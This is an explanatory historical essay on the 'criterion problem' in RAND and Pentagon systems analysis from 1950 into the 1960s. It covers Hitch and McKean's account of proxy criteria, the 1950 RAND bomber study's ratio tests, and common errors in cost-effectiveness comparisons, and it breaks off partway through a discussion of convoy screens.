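# The criterion problem in Cold War systems analysis and cost-effectiveness studies

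## What a criterion is and how systems analysis reached the Pentagon

The criterion problem is the difficulty of choosing the test by which an analysis ranks options. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, were using the name by 1951. RAND worked mainly for the US Air Force, and its staff had begun to compare bombers, bases and air defenses by estimating what each option would achieve and what it would cost, then recommending the best one. They needed a rule for deciding which was best, and any rule they picked was only a stand-in for what the Air Force or the country wanted. In the early 1960s some of these economists moved to the Pentagon, where Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense in 1961, and their methods helped decide which weapons the United States bought.

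### The parts of an analysis

Charles Hitch, who headed RAND's economics division, listed the parts of a systems analysis in *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis* (1955). The objective is whatever the decision-maker wants to achieve, measurable or not. The alternatives are the different weapons, bases or plans that might achieve it. Each alternative has a cost. A model, usually a set of equations, relates these parts so that the analyst can work out what each alternative would accomplish and what it would use up. The criterion is the rule for choosing among the alternatives.

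*Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (1953), the text of a lecture by Hitch's colleague Roland McKean, defines the cost of a program as what you give up to have it. If a firm already owns trucks, the cost of using them is the money they would fetch if sold, or the use another department could make of them, regardless of what the firm originally paid. A private firm can usually look up a market price, but a general has a harder time valuing bombers already in service.

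McKean thought the main danger lay in the criterion. In principle, he argued, a government would add up the total welfare that each policy would produce and choose the policy with the largest total. Nobody can calculate those totals, so analysts use something easier to measure that they hope will move in the same direction. McKean called this a "proximate indicator" and argued that every criterion used in practice is one.

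He illustrated it with a firm choosing how to deliver machine parts to its customers. The firm wants profit, but its researchers probably cannot work out how each delivery system would affect profit. They might instead look for the most deliveries or the most revenue at a given cost, or the cheapest way to guarantee delivery within 48 hours. These tests all sound sensible, but there is no reason to expect them to favor the same system. The 48-hour test, for example, does not measure whether the parts arrive undamaged. Even profit is an incomplete test, since one policy may offer more money but carry a greater risk of ruin, and someone must then decide how much risk is worth taking.

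To illustrate a badly chosen criterion, McKean borrowed the example of a football player who makes a brilliant 90-yard run to the wrong goal. His second example is closer to the cases that matter here. A motorcycle policeman outside Chicago was gaining on a speeding motorist, who had secretly souped up his car and suddenly accelerated away. The policeman, judging his own speed by the gap between them, concluded that his motorcycle had stopped, and got off. Unlike the football player, who had the wrong end in view, the policeman was relying on a proxy for his speed that had served him well until the motorist changed his behavior.

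Asking only for efficiency does not avoid this problem, although efficiency sounds neutral. McKean argued that efficiency means useful output divided by input, so it depends on what counts as "useful". Energy is conserved, so every steam engine would be 100 per cent efficient if all output counted. Someone has to decide which output is wanted before the engineer can calculate efficiency.

### Why the wartime tests were easier

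A decade earlier, analysts had managed well enough and seldom worried about criteria. They worked in operations research, the quantitative study of how to use existing forces or equipment better, which grew up in the Second World War. Hitch's example was the choice of formation for American bombers attacking targets deep in Germany. The number of B-17s was limited, and the targets, bombs and German defenses were fixed in any given month. The obvious criterion was therefore to lose as few bombers as possible for a given amount of target destruction. An analyst could instead seek the most destruction for a given number of bombers lost, and the answer would be the same for the same scale of attack.

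The analysts also found out quickly whether they were right, as Barry Watts, who in 2001 and 2002 ran the Pentagon office descended from McNamara's analysis staff, points out in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* (2017). British scientists had to advise whether Atlantic convoys should be large or small, and whether Coastal Command should paint its night-flying bombers black or white. Combat soon showed the results of using large convoys and white bombers.

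The wartime criteria were obvious because the questions were narrow. People disagreed, and still do, about how to judge whether the bombing of Germany as a whole had worked. Watts notes that the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who judged the campaign a failure, relied mainly on how long it took for German war production to fall. The campaign looks much better when judged by the fighters that Germany pulled back from other fronts, the share of its war effort that went into air defense, and the Allied control of the air over Normandy.

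### Choosing weapons for a future war

Systems analysis was RAND's attempt to extend operations research from the use of today's forces to the choice of future ones. Hitch saw no sharp line between the two, but he thought the move into the future put analysts "in a different ball park", and he used arithmetic to show why. In the formation problem, an analyst might have two, four or at most sixteen cases to compare. When the question is which bomber or missile to develop, speed, range, altitude, bases, targets, bombs and enemy defenses can all vary. Ten such variables with only two possible values each give 2¹⁰ combinations, a little over a thousand. With four values each, there are 4¹⁰, over a million. The analyst has to discard most of the problem before starting, and Hitch admitted that the choice of what to discard rested mostly on "sheer judgment".

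Guessing does not solve this problem. Hitch imagined an analyst who makes a best guess about each of ten uncertain matters, such as whether allies will still lend the United States air bases, and has a 60 per cent chance of being right on each. If the guesses are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. A study based only on those guesses would almost certainly be about a future that does not happen.

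Choosing a criterion is difficult because the objective itself is hard to define. Hitch took the most ambitious question he could think of, the best composition of the Air Force from 1956 to 1966. The best force for a thermonuclear war is not the best force for a small war on the periphery, so it is not enough to define the objective as deterring or winning war. Concentrating on missiles might be exactly right for 1966 but leave the country weak in 1960. Gains and costs also come in different units. An analyst can count the enemy targets destroyed and the aircraft, crews and dollars lost, but there is no accepted rate of exchange for subtracting the losses from the gains. Watts observes that, with no war going on, there were no combat results to correct a bad criterion. The Air Force might live with the consequences for ten or fifteen years.

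Hitch did not think this made the work worthless, and one of his examples is persuasive. Some years before 1955, Air Defense Command was arming certain interceptors so that each had, by its own estimate, a 50 per cent chance of shooting down a bomber it had intercepted. Experienced officers thought this was excellent, since nothing in the last war had come close. RAND's analysts looked at the whole system and assumed that the defenders would face one massive atomic strike, or very few. They found that buying and operating the interceptors cost so much that even lavish spending on armament would barely change the total. Heavier armament would raise the defense's killing power by nearly half, while the extra weight would reduce aircraft performance by about five per cent. Saving money on the armament was therefore absurd. Hitch conceded that some officers had worked this out on their own, but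 the doctrine did not change until RAND presented its study.

Hitch's broader defense was that critics of systems analysis could not escape the criterion problem by giving up systems analysis. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and Congress faced the same conflicts between objectives when they argued in words, and words made those conflicts easier to obscure. That seems right, but Hitch also remarked that a clever systems analysis could hide a conflict as well as a clever essay could.

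A third term, cost-effectiveness study, means a comparison of alternatives by what each achieves on a stated measure and what each costs. These terms were used loosely. The encyclopedia entry *Economics of Defense* uses both "cost-effectiveness analyses" and "systems analyses" for such comparisons in defense, and applies "operations research" particularly to comparisons of ways of operating. Here, systems analysis means the wider activity, which includes inventing and redesigning the alternatives, and a cost-effectiveness study is the comparison itself.

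### From Project RAND to McNamara's staff

The Army Air Forces set up Project RAND in December 1945, under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company. General Henry "Hap" Arnold, their commander, wanted to keep scientists working full time on military problems after the war. Its first report, on man-made satellites, appeared in May 1946. It was hard for RAND to give the Air Force disinterested advice from inside an aircraft manufacturer, and it became a separate non-profit corporation on 14 May 1948, according to *RAND Corporation*, a history from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research.

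Its official task was to recommend the "preferred instrumentalities" of air warfare between continents, so it needed a criterion for what was "preferred" from the first day. In a classified essay in January 1946, the mathematician Warren Weaver, who had led the government's Applied Mathematics Panel during the war, set out his hopes for a mathematical science of warfare built on a general theory of "military worth". As a criterion, he had in mind something like profit in business, the largest excess of return over cost. If anyone had found such a measure, the criterion problem would have disappeared, because every bomber, base and radar would have had a value on one scale.

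Weaver declined to become RAND's director, but his idea of military worth shaped the organization. On his recommendation, RAND hired John Williams, who had worked under him during the war, to run an Evaluation of Military Worth Section. In September 1947 RAND brought social scientists together in New York to find out what they could contribute, and military worth came up repeatedly. RAND's managers decided that engineers and mathematicians could not determine it alone. In 1948 they created a social science division and an economics division, and put Hitch, whom Williams had known at Oxford, in charge of economics.

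The economists were the skeptics. In January 1951 Hitch and five colleagues circulated a paper called *What Is the Best System?*, the earliest statement of the criterion problem that Watts knows of. They wrote that choosing the best weapons would require a function that gives the value to society of every outcome, and that nobody had such a function or knew how to derive one. Analysts would so have to make do with partial tests that were at least consistent with the larger aim. In 1952 RAND's management gave up on a rigorous science of warfare. Watts goes further and argues that no general method for choosing criteria exists, though he calls this a conjecture, supported by cases, that may never be open to proof.

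None of this had yet changed how the Pentagon divided its money. Two RAND economists, Alain Enthoven and Henry Rowen, described that process in *Defense Planning and Organization* (1961) and compared the armed services to a college student living on his father's money. The student asks for law books one day and a car the next, instead of dividing a fixed income among competing uses, and what he gets depends on what he asks for. The services likewise submitted "requirements", civilian officials and Congress tried to weed them out, and the parties bargained. Hardly anyone asked which of several alternatives would do the job best for the money. Enthoven and Rowen wanted to keep the services separate, because rivalry produced ideas and informed criticism. They wanted competing groups to propose alternatives and a central staff able to choose among them.

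McNamara made Hitch his comptroller, the Pentagon's chief budget official, in 1961. Enthoven was already working there. According to the interviewer's summary of his career in Enthoven's *Oral History Transcript* (1968), he left RAND for the Defense Department's research and engineering office in 1960, became Deputy Comptroller for Systems Analysis in 1961, and rose to Assistant Secretary in July 1965.

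The Defense Department introduced the planning-programming-budgeting system (PPBS) in 1961. It grouped spending by purpose, such as nuclear retaliation, and showed what each program would cost over several years. Enthoven led the Systems Analysis Office, the civilian staff that reviewed the services' proposals for the Secretary.

The office continued after its founders left. *Financial managers* (2020), a post on the defense procurement blog Acquisition Talk, traces it through a demotion under Melvin Laird, Secretary of Defense from 1969, to today's Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation office.

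Criteria carried more weight once the analysts moved from RAND, where their client could ignore their advice, to the Pentagon, where they worked for the man who made the decisions. A military service that disliked a criterion now had to argue against it.

One question to ask about each case from 1950 to Vietnam is whether the criterion decided the result. One can check this by keeping the same alternatives and data, changing the criterion, and seeing whether a different option wins. If one option wins on every reasonable criterion, the choice of criterion did no harm.

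The RAND economists leaned in different directions on who should choose the criterion. McKean thought that the researcher usually "must and should" select it, since nobody was going to give him one, although he allowed that a study might sometimes just list what each option offered, like a consumer magazine comparing television sets. Two years later, Hitch wrote that decision-makers often differ in their ultimate values, and that in such cases the analyst can only tell them to choose System X if they want an Air Force that will do A, and System Y if they want one that will do B. An analyst who follows Hitch's advice hands the decision back to the client, but still picks which goals the client sees.

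## The 1950 RAND bomber study

In March 1950, ten months before Hitch and his colleagues circulated *What Is the Best System?*, RAND used its *Strategic Bombing Systems Analysis* (R-173) to advise the Air Force on which atomic bombs and bombers to buy next. Edwin Paxson, who had done operations research for the US Eighth Air Force in England during the war, had run the main analysis since 1947. He recommended large numbers of cheap turboprops, aircraft whose turbine engines drive propellers. The Air Force was already buying jets and rejected his recommendation. The full text of R-173 was still classified when Szalai (2014) examined the episode in *Wor(l)ds of Dr. Strangelove*. Most of what the public knows about its calculations comes from a summary dated 1 March 1950, which Watts quotes, and from historians who saw related papers at RAND.

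### How the question shrank

The work began in 1946, both to build the mathematical science of warfare that Warren Weaver had hoped for and to give the Air Force quick advice on the bombers it would soon have, the B-29, B-50 and B-36. An interim study that year dealt almost entirely with engineering matters such as weight, payload, engines and wings. According to Watts, by June 1947 the group was estimating, for the years out to 1955, the probabilities that a base would be usable, that a bomber would get past Soviet defenses, that its crew would identify the target, and that the bomb would release, work and hit.

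Paxson tried to put every part of an atomic attack into equations. Designing the best airplane alone required well over a hundred. He and his assistant Edward Quade used game theory to model a duel between a bomber and an interceptor. They gave the interceptor a 60 per cent chance of a kill from a position where the figure had been 2 per cent in the Second World War. This thirtyfold error mattered because Paxson later ranked bombers partly by how many the enemy would shoot down.

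In June 1949 the Air Force asked RAND what diameter a new atomic bomb should have. Frank Collbohm, who ran RAND, used the request and a deadline of January 1950 to make Paxson's team complete a study. Paxson restated the problem as which bombs and aircraft would do the most damage in an initial strike, given a fixed amount of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium used in bombs) and a fixed sum to buy, operate and maintain a bomber force at full strength for four years. Even this narrower question left some 400,000 combinations of bomb and bomber to compare, and dozens of variables, many of which depended on one another.

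In a 1988 interview that Szalai quotes, Quade said of systems analysis that "usually you start with what's mainly a mess" and then try to extract a definite problem from it. Szalai adds that RAND's analysts often changed the question partway through, which sometimes changed the results. Paxson made the work manageable by rewording a question about air war as a question about one raid.

### Three ratios and two bombers

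Paxson used three tests, each of them a ratio to maximize. Watts gives the aircraft that came out best on each:

| Ratio | Gross weight of the best bomber |
|---|---|
| Damage inflicted, ignoring losses, for a fixed cost | about 107,000 lb |
| Damage inflicted per pound of aircraft lost | about 107,000 lb |
| Damage inflicted per aircrew (that is, per airplane) lost | about 170,000 lb |

The third test produced a bomber nearly 60 per cent heavier because it counted losses in crews. By that measure, losing a large bomber is no worse than losing a small one, so there is an advantage in giving each crew a larger airplane. When losses are counted in pounds, the extra weight adds to the loss each time a bomber is shot down.

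The two results also limit how much the aircraft can have differed in damage per aircraft lost. Let *r* be the heavy bomber's figure divided by the light bomber's. The heavy bomber won on this measure, so *r* is at least 1. The light bomber won on damage per pound lost, so *r* is at most 170/107, or about 1.59, assuming that Paxson measured lost pounds by gross weight. The heavy bomber therefore did between 0 and 59 per cent more damage for each aircraft lost. Anywhere in that range, the better bomber depends on whether losing crews or losing hardware matters more, which further calculation cannot settle.

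Because the cost in the first ratio is fixed, dividing by it doesn't change the ranking, and the test is simply which force does the most damage for the money. In the other two ratios the denominator can vary, so a force that does little damage but loses almost nothing could rank first. Hitch and McKean later found this fault in ratio tests generally. Weaver had wanted to subtract cost from return, which requires a common unit. Division avoids the need for one, but it also makes it easy to miss that nobody has decided what a crew is worth.

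Changing the criterion from one ratio to another changed the best weight but not the best engine. Under all three ratios, the best bomber was a turboprop that flew without refueling, and the Air Force's objection was to the engine.

### The choices outside the ratios

To find out why the turboprop won, one has to look at what Paxson's team fixed before they calculated any ratio.

The RAND analysts considered only one strike. Watts thinks they had in mind something like the war plan TROJAN, which the Joint Chiefs approved in January 1949 and which called for 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. In the war plans of the time, the Soviet Union would attack first with conventional forces. American troops in Western Europe would fall back to the Rhine and eventually hold at the Pyrenees while the bombers destroyed Soviet industry. But a president might prefer a limited first strike that gave Moscow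 a reason to halt its offensive, or an attack on Soviet nuclear forces instead of cities. Total damage is a poor measure of success for either option, and the best bomber for one big raid may not be the best for these.

They also assigned the bombers no later missions. Whether an aircraft returned did not affect the first ratio. A returning bomber improved the other two only because it was not counted among the losses in the denominator. The crews' lives entered the analysis only as the denominator of the third ratio.

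President Truman's budget for the year from July 1949 held defense to $14.3 billion, and the team assumed that money would stay tight. It also assumed that as late as 1960 the United States would have only atomic bombs with yields in the thousands of tons of TNT. At the end of January 1950, a few weeks before RAND issued the study, Truman announced that the country would pursue the hydrogen bomb. The United States first tested a thermonuclear device in November 1952, and a production weapon entered service in 1955. Fissile material did not stay scarce either, and the American stockpile grew from 299 bombs at the end of 1950 to more than 12,000 weapons in 1959.

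Information about targets was also poor. American planners' newest pictures of the Soviet Union were German aerial photographs from 1942 and 1943, and crews could not be sure of finding some of the cities, let alone particular factories, at night or in bad weather. The study's damage figures therefore look rather too precise, regardless of what they are divided by.

### The Air Force's objections

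The loudest critic was General George Kenney at the Air University, the Air Force's school for its officers. In June 1950 he wrote to the chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, to complain about RAND's "budget" bombers, and he had his staff prepare a detailed critique. Watts reports two main arguments from it.

Kenney's staff argued first that the turboprop won because Paxson had assumed a small budget, and that with more money jets would be more efficient. A likely reason is that the supply of fissile material was fixed, so extra money could not buy more bombs, only a better chance that each one arrived, which a faster aircraft might provide. The assumption of a small budget was soon outdated. North Korea invaded the South the same month, and the Defense Department's budget authority passed $47 billion for fiscal 1951 and $60 billion for 1952.

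Their other argument concerned what they called salvage value. Bombers that survived the first strike could fly again, and the staff thought that a study of several strikes would probably favor the jet. That does not follow from Paxson's results. If a type of bomber loses a fraction *q* of its aircraft on every strike, each aircraft flies an average of 1/*q* strikes, or five if the enemy shoots down one in five each time. If each aircraft does average damage *d* per strike, it does *d*/*q* over its life. This is damage per aircraft lost, Paxson's third ratio, on which the heavy turboprop scored best. If his figures were right, the jet could do better than the heavy turboprop in a long campaign only if the same money bought more jets, even though the turboprop's appeal was its low cost.

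A jet could still have ranked first for a campaign of two or three strikes by doing fairly well on both cost and losses without being best on either. Otherwise, Kenney's staff needed different loss estimates for a jet to rank first. It was reasonable to want them, given the trouble Paxson and Quade had with their duel model.

The Air Force preferred jets even without these arguments. It had settled on an all-jet design for the B-52 with Boeing in October 1948, and a month later it ordered 87 of the medium-range B-47. Paxson was asking it to reverse course. Still, the turboprop was not an eccentric idea. *The B-52 and Jet Propulsion*, a case study of how the Air Force chose the jet, includes Boeing's comparison of basic turboprop and turbojet models.

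The main weakness of early jets was their short range, because they burned so much fuel. According to *The Jetmakers*, a history of the aircraft industry, aerial refueling overcame this limit and sped up the development of jet bombers, and the Air Force bought tankers in large numbers from 1951. The Air Force badly wanted jet bombers because jet fighters had done well against slower piston-engined bombers. Paxson's preferred aircraft flew without tankers. Comparing only unrefueled bombers leaves out the best remedy for the jet's short range, and changing the criterion does not correct that omission.

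Szalai writes that the results ran completely counter to Air Force doctrine and that the study "was quickly scrapped". Its rejection does not show that its advice was wrong, and some senior officers liked it. The Senior Officers Board, which drew up the Air Force's long-range plans for research and procurement, included people who sympathized with Paxson's attention to cost, at least until the Korean War.

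### How far the criterion was to blame

Watts concludes that the ratios, the scenario and the budget together produced a recommendation that the Air Force was right to reject. He thinks the deeper mistake was trying to build a rigorous science of war at all. He may well be right, but the three causes are worth separating because each was flawed in a different way.

The ratios decided the weight of the bomber. They probably did not decide the engine, since three quite different ones gave the same result.

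If Kenney's staff were right, the budget RAND assumed may have decided the choice of engine, though it was a forecast and not a test of merit. The forecast was sensible in 1949, when the President was holding defense spending down, and RAND could hardly have predicted the Korean War. But it could have shown the Air Force how the best bomber changed as the budget grew. If jets overtook turboprops at some level of spending, that level would have been the most useful number in the study, and it would have remained useful after the war began in June 1950.

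The criterion itself failed because it assumed a single strike. That assumption was partly a forecast about how a war would go, but it was also a judgment about what bombers are for, and once Paxson had written it into the problem, all three ratios depended on it. The United States wanted to deter a war, or to come out of one in tolerable shape. The study used damage in the first raid as a proxy for those aims, and comparing the 400,000 combinations could not show whether more damage would further them. The error about the budget became apparent within months, but only a nuclear war could have tested the judgment about the single strike.

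Watts also thinks the B-52's long service "goes far to vindicate" the officers who rejected the turboprop. The aircraft entered service in 1955. When Watts wrote in 2017, 76 of the 102 built in 1961 and 1962 were still in the active inventory, and the Air Force expected to fly them until at least 2040.

The B-52's long service is weak evidence about the 1950 analysis. Paxson ranked aircraft by the damage they would do in one atomic strike, and the B-52 has never flown one. It lasted because the Air Force kept rebuilding it and found other work for it, including carrying precision-guided conventional weapons. Nobody built the turboprop fleet, so there is no service record to compare with the B-52's. The B-47 would be a fairer comparison for the 1950s, since the Air Force bought more than 2,000 of them and had 28 wings by 1958, but it never fought an atomic war either. Judging a bomber by its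 years of service also adds a fourth criterion that Paxson did not use, with a time horizon far beyond his four years.

The B-52 does support the smaller point that a bomber can be very valuable for purposes other than the one raid, and Paxson's analysis set that value at zero.

### A study that declined to optimize

In the same years, RAND researchers working on another large study, on defending the United States against air attack, took almost the opposite approach. The Air Force had asked what defenses would be technically possible and economically feasible. James Lipp, an aeronautical engineer, led the work, and RAND issued the revised version in February 1948 as a short memorandum, RM-28.

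Lipp's group devoted half of the study to its assumptions. They wrote that a central purpose of American policy had to be preventing major war, and that the Soviet Union was the only enemy that could develop the means for an atomic attack. Because American law and tradition ruled out a massive strike without warning or provocation, they expected that the Soviets would probably strike first. Watts reports that the group thought fully effective interception of such an attack between 1952 and 1960 would be "difficult or even impossible". A single bomber could destroy a city, and the physicist Louis Ridenour, who contributed to the study, had already argued in 1946 that even a defense that worked nine times in ten would leave the country in ruins.

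They then declined to recommend a system. They said that whether a feasible defense was desirable depended on the whole structure of international relations, and they did not think engineers could settle this by comparing interceptors. Their one comparison of value for money was that a first-class intelligence system would buy more defense than the same sum spent on any defensive system they could conceive of.

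Watts admires RM-28, which did ask what the defenses were for before trying to measure how good they were. But it made no recommendation, so avoiding a bad one was easier. The Air Force still had to decide what to buy, and the memorandum did not rank interceptors, missiles or radars. The United States went on to spend heavily on all of them. By mid-1957 it had 58 battalions of Nike anti-aircraft missiles and 69 squadrons of all-weather interceptors.

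In May 1948 the philosopher Abraham Kaplan made a more general version of the same argument in RAND's *The Concept of Military Worth*. He called the problem one of "staggering complexity" and argued that military technology alone could not settle it, because the worth of a military action depends on its total objectives and on the whole social process around it. But RAND describes the paper as an attempt to identify the elements of military worth so that empirical research could measure each one. Kaplan's argument gave RAND a warning against treating damage per dollar as military worth almost two years before it finished R-173.

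Szalai thinks the bomber study's failure helped push RAND toward social scientists, who could deal with matters such as Kremlin politics that earlier studies had left out because nobody could quantify them. RAND had begun that move in 1948, so the failure may have strengthened it but did not start it.

The papers that followed show clearer signs of change. Ansoff, Baldwin and colleagues (1951), in *Outline of a Study for the Plans Analysis Section*, proposed to examine the choice of weapons in several types of war instead of one. RAND (1951) set out the main assumptions of its next large study, on air defense, before publishing the full results, and invited the Air Force to challenge them. But Johnson and Thompson (1953), in *A sensitivity study of a strategic air attack situation*, still analyzed a single attack on the Soviet Union, though they varied the strength of the Soviet defenses.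 After the air defense study, RAND's managers decided to attempt nothing so broad again and to look for smaller problems with large payoffs, such as where to base the bombers.

The Air Force rejected both Paxson's bombers and his bombs, but the Senior Officers Board and much of the service soon embraced his method, systems analysis. According to Watts, many airmen saw that its apparent scientific rigor would help them compete with the other services for money.

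## How Hitch and McKean explained wrong criteria

Hitch, McKean and several colleagues spent much of the 1950s asking why able analysts kept choosing bad criteria. Their first answer was *What Is the Best System?*, a RAND paper of January 1951 (D-860) whose first-named author was the economist Armen Alchian. Watts quotes it at length. Analysts had no social utility function, the paper's term for a measure of every outcome's value to society. Even without one, the authors thought they could show that some criteria were logically wrong and would "not discriminate between good systems and bad, except by accident."

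They split the missing utility function into an objectives function, which covers things that raise society's utility, such as Soviet targets destroyed in a bombing campaign, and a cost function, which covers things that lower it, such as dollars spent. The best system is the one whose objectives total exceeds its cost total by the most. They borrowed the split, loosely, from a technique for solving differential equations. It spares the analyst from valuing everything in the country at once, but it works only if the two parts are independent. If a destroyed target is worth less to a country that has ruined itself to destroy it, subtracting costs from objectives gives the wrong answer.

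Neither the objectives nor the costs are easy to specify. Hitch and McKean wrote that in choosing an objectives function "there can be no escape from the need for judgment", since most of the political aims of a war are not quantities. Dollars measure a general claim on the nation's labor and stocks, but they leave out the lives lost in the campaign. A test built from these measures gives an incomplete answer, but Hitch and McKean required it to be consistent with the full function of objectives and costs, so that a better score means more social utility within what the test measures.

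Many engineering tests failed that condition. Hitch and McKean argued that maximizing a physical output per unit of a physical input will normally pick a wasteful system. Repeatedly doubling one input hardly ever keeps doubling output, and most activities use several scarce inputs, so a test based on economizing on one of them wastes the rest. McKean later gave the example of an office that judges itself by letters written per typist. It can improve its score by buying every typist the most expensive machine on the market. RAND's 1950 bomber study had used two such tests, damage per pound of aircraft lost and damage per crew lost.

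### Incomplete optimization and sub-optimization

Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, complained that analysts usually took the first plausible test they thought of, or tried several and compromised among the answers. He thought the operations research literature had neglected the matter, although Morse and Kimball had given a chapter to "measures of effectiveness" in *Methods of Operations Research* in 1950. *Combat Problems, Weapon Systems, and the Theory of Allocation*, a follow-up in the same journal, quotes his view that economic theory was the only discipline to have explored what operational criteria are like and how lower-level choices relate to higher-level ones.

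McKean elaborated Hitch's argument in a 1953 lecture. He explained that to optimize fully, you would have to compare every possible use of your resources, allow for every event outside your control, and then maximize what you actually want. Nobody can do any of this, and McKean called what people do instead incomplete optimization.

In McKean's example of the firm that delivers machine parts, researchers might compare the railroad with a fleet of trucks and never think of air freight. They may also miss alternatives that seem unrelated, since bookkeepers and overhead cranes compete for the same money, as pianos and gumdrops do in a household. Events can also overturn the answer, for example if management moves the plant or business booms on the West Coast. And the test itself is only a stand-in for profit. McKean warned that some partial optimizations "may give worse results than flipping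 coins," so he did not assume that they were at least a step in the right direction.

Sub-optimization is the special case that comes from delegation. A firm's directors or a government's ministers can't make every decision, so they divide the money among departments, and each department chooses from a narrower list by its own test. Even a single person does this, by setting aside a sum for clothes and later choosing a suit. The local test may conflict with the general aim. A sales department that maximizes sales per dollar of selling expense may reduce the firm's profit, and so may a foreman who minimizes the number of rejects, perhaps by running the line too slowly. McKean thought criteria could stray further in government, where an office that counts licenses granted per dollar has no equivalent of profit to check against.

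McKean (1957), in *Criteria of efficiency in government expenditures*, accepted that governments must break their problems into manageable pieces and risk judging the pieces inconsistently. He said analysts should use the test that top executives would use if they had to examine the problem themselves.

McKean also discussed charging the lower levels for what they use, a remedy that needs no analyst. The Navy was already selling clothing, printing and sea transport to other military units instead of providing them free, so the users noticed that these things had other uses. A soldier who buys his clothes from an allowance will look after them about as well as the Defense Department would like, but McKean doubted that he should have to buy his own hand grenades. Charging for clothes works because thrift with clothes serves the higher aim, so even this remedy requires someone to know what that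 aim is.

### Ten targets for a billion dollars

In *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960), Hitch and McKean gave a chapter to the choice of criteria and listed four common errors. McKean expanded the list to eight in his chapter for Quade's 1964 volume, *Analysis for Military Decisions*. The first error on both lists, which Watts reproduces, is ignoring the absolute size of the gain or cost.

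McKean's example compares two bombing systems by the number of targets each destroys per dollar. The third row of the table, which is not his, shows what the example depends on.

| System | Targets destroyed | Cost | Targets per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small system, already on hand | 10 | $1 billion | 10 |
| Large system | 200 | $50 billion | 4 |
| Twenty copies of the small system, at constant cost | 200 | $20 billion | 10 |

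The small system has the better ratio, but McKean rejected the ratio as a test because the small system might "merely invite and lose a war inexpensively." A ratio puts no limit on scale, so the same test could just as well select a $500 billion force. He thought the test would probably favor old weapons, which is plausible because an air force that already owns them pays only to keep them going.

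His verdict is right if the Air Force can't buy more of the small system. If it can, and each additional copy destroys as many targets as the first at the same cost, then twenty copies destroy the same 200 targets as the large system for $30 billion less, and the ratio is a good guide. In general, if one copy destroys *g* targets at cost *c*, a budget *B* buys *B*/*c* copies, which destroy *B* × *g*/*c* targets. The system with the highest ratio therefore destroys the most targets at every budget large enough to buy whole copies.

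Constant cost is a strong assumption for a weapon "already on hand". The factory may have closed, or the first copy may have taken the ten easiest targets, leaving 190 that are deeper inside the country or better defended. If each additional copy costs 9 per cent more than the one before, twenty copies cost about $51 billion, slightly more than the large system. The two ratios, 10 and 4, don't show whether additional copies would cost more or be less effective.

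The remedy is either to set a budget and look for the greatest effect, or to set an effect and look for the lowest cost. The large system is the better choice if the budget is $50 billion and no additional copies can be bought, or if the task is to destroy 200 targets. The small system is the better choice if the budget is $1 billion or the task is to destroy ten targets. The two methods agree when the budget and the effect match, and both keep the scale fixed.

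But someone still has to choose the budget or the effect, and in this example that choice determines which system looks better. The second error Hitch and McKean described was setting the wrong size of gain or cost. Moving from the small system to the large one destroys 190 more targets for another $49 billion, or about $258 million each, compared with $100 million each for the small system's ten. If destroying a target is worth $150 million to the country, the small system yields a net gain of $500 million and the large one a net loss of $20 billion. If it is worth $300 million, the small system gains $2 billion and the large one gains $10 billion.

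Hitch and McKean took gain minus cost as the right test in principle, but it can favor either system, depending on whether a target is worth more than $258 million. Nobody knew what a target was worth. An analyst can at least repeat the comparison at several budgets, which the 1950 bomber study did not do, and show the client at what budget the preferred system changes.

### The other errors

When analysts fix the effect and compare costs, they must also choose the right effect. In 1953 McKean gave the example of an oil company comparing ways to store petroleum products. The company might look for the cheapest method that keeps gum content below some level, but it would have to decide whether to measure the gum after two months or six. A petroleum expert could name a dozen other properties that matter, including sediment, color and ash. The cheapest way to meet a target for one property may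 make the others worse, and the researcher will not see this because the test measures only one.

Analysts can also measure costs wrongly. McKean had already warned against charging equipment at its original price instead of its value in another use. *Professor Koopman on Fallacies* (Hitch, 1956) commented on an address to the Operations Research Society of America in which Koopman had blamed some of the most glaring errors on the use of money as a measure of effort. Hitch agreed, but guessed that analysts made more mistakes by avoiding money. He thought scientists and engineers were uncomfortable with it and preferred man-hours, tons of steel or total waiting time. Money puts many scarce inputs on one scale, which letters per typist fails to do. Hitch did not want it used everywhere, however, and thought money costs were irrelevant in Koopman's own examples.

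A spillover is a gain or cost that falls outside the part of the organization that the analyst counts. If the delivery department uses its own trucks, the production department may have to ship other goods in partial carloads, which costs more. The trucks may also carry advertising, which benefits the sales department. McKean wanted analysts to look for both kinds of spillover. He said that when the delivery target is fixed, they should subtract the value of any bonus gain from the cost of the method that produced it. He took the idea from the economics of pollution, where a factory that burns soft coal leaves its neighbors to pay for the extra laundry. Watts suggests that the 1950 bomber study also missed a spillover, because choosing a turboprop fleet would have meant neglecting the jet technology that the Air Force has used ever since.

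McKean's 1964 list adds uncertainty and time. An average can hide both, and an analyst with a good measure of the outcome still needs a rule for choosing when they matter. Suppose that one bomber force destroys 100 targets whatever happens, while another has even odds of destroying 250 if its bases survive or none if they don't. The second has the higher average, 125, but a country that wants to be certain of retaliating would prefer the first. McKean had pointed out in 1953 that a manager can't use "maximize profit" to choose between a policy that earns more this year and one that earns more next year without deciding how much a profit now is worth compared with one later.

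He also warned against the "overdetermined" test, which asks for the most gain at the least cost and is nearly always impossible to satisfy. The large bombing system destroys more targets than the small one but also costs more, so neither passes. Buying nothing, if that is allowed, costs least of all. An option passes only if it is at least as good as the others on both gain and cost and better on one, which economists call dominance. Otherwise, an analyst who claims to have applied the test has traded gain against cost without telling the client the rate.

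The last entry on the 1964 list is applying good criteria to the wrong problems. A researcher might use a good criterion to find the cheapest truck route when the firm should have been considering moving the plant. RAND's *Pitfalls of analysis* (1959) made the related point that the question matters more than the model.

Kahn and Mann (1957) warned in *Techniques of Systems Analysis* that although almost any honest and technically competent person could produce something useful during the war, on the broader problems of systems analysis "competent, honest people often don't do very well."

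### Submarines and convoys

Hitch's best example of a bad criterion came from the apparently simple wartime problem of how to arrange warships in a screen around merchant ships to protect them from submarines. Koopman had suggested judging a screen's defensive value by the probability that it stops submarines from getting through. Hitch replied that this criterion bore "the familiar marks of casual selection," since the way to let the fewest submarines through is probably to keep all the ships in harbor.

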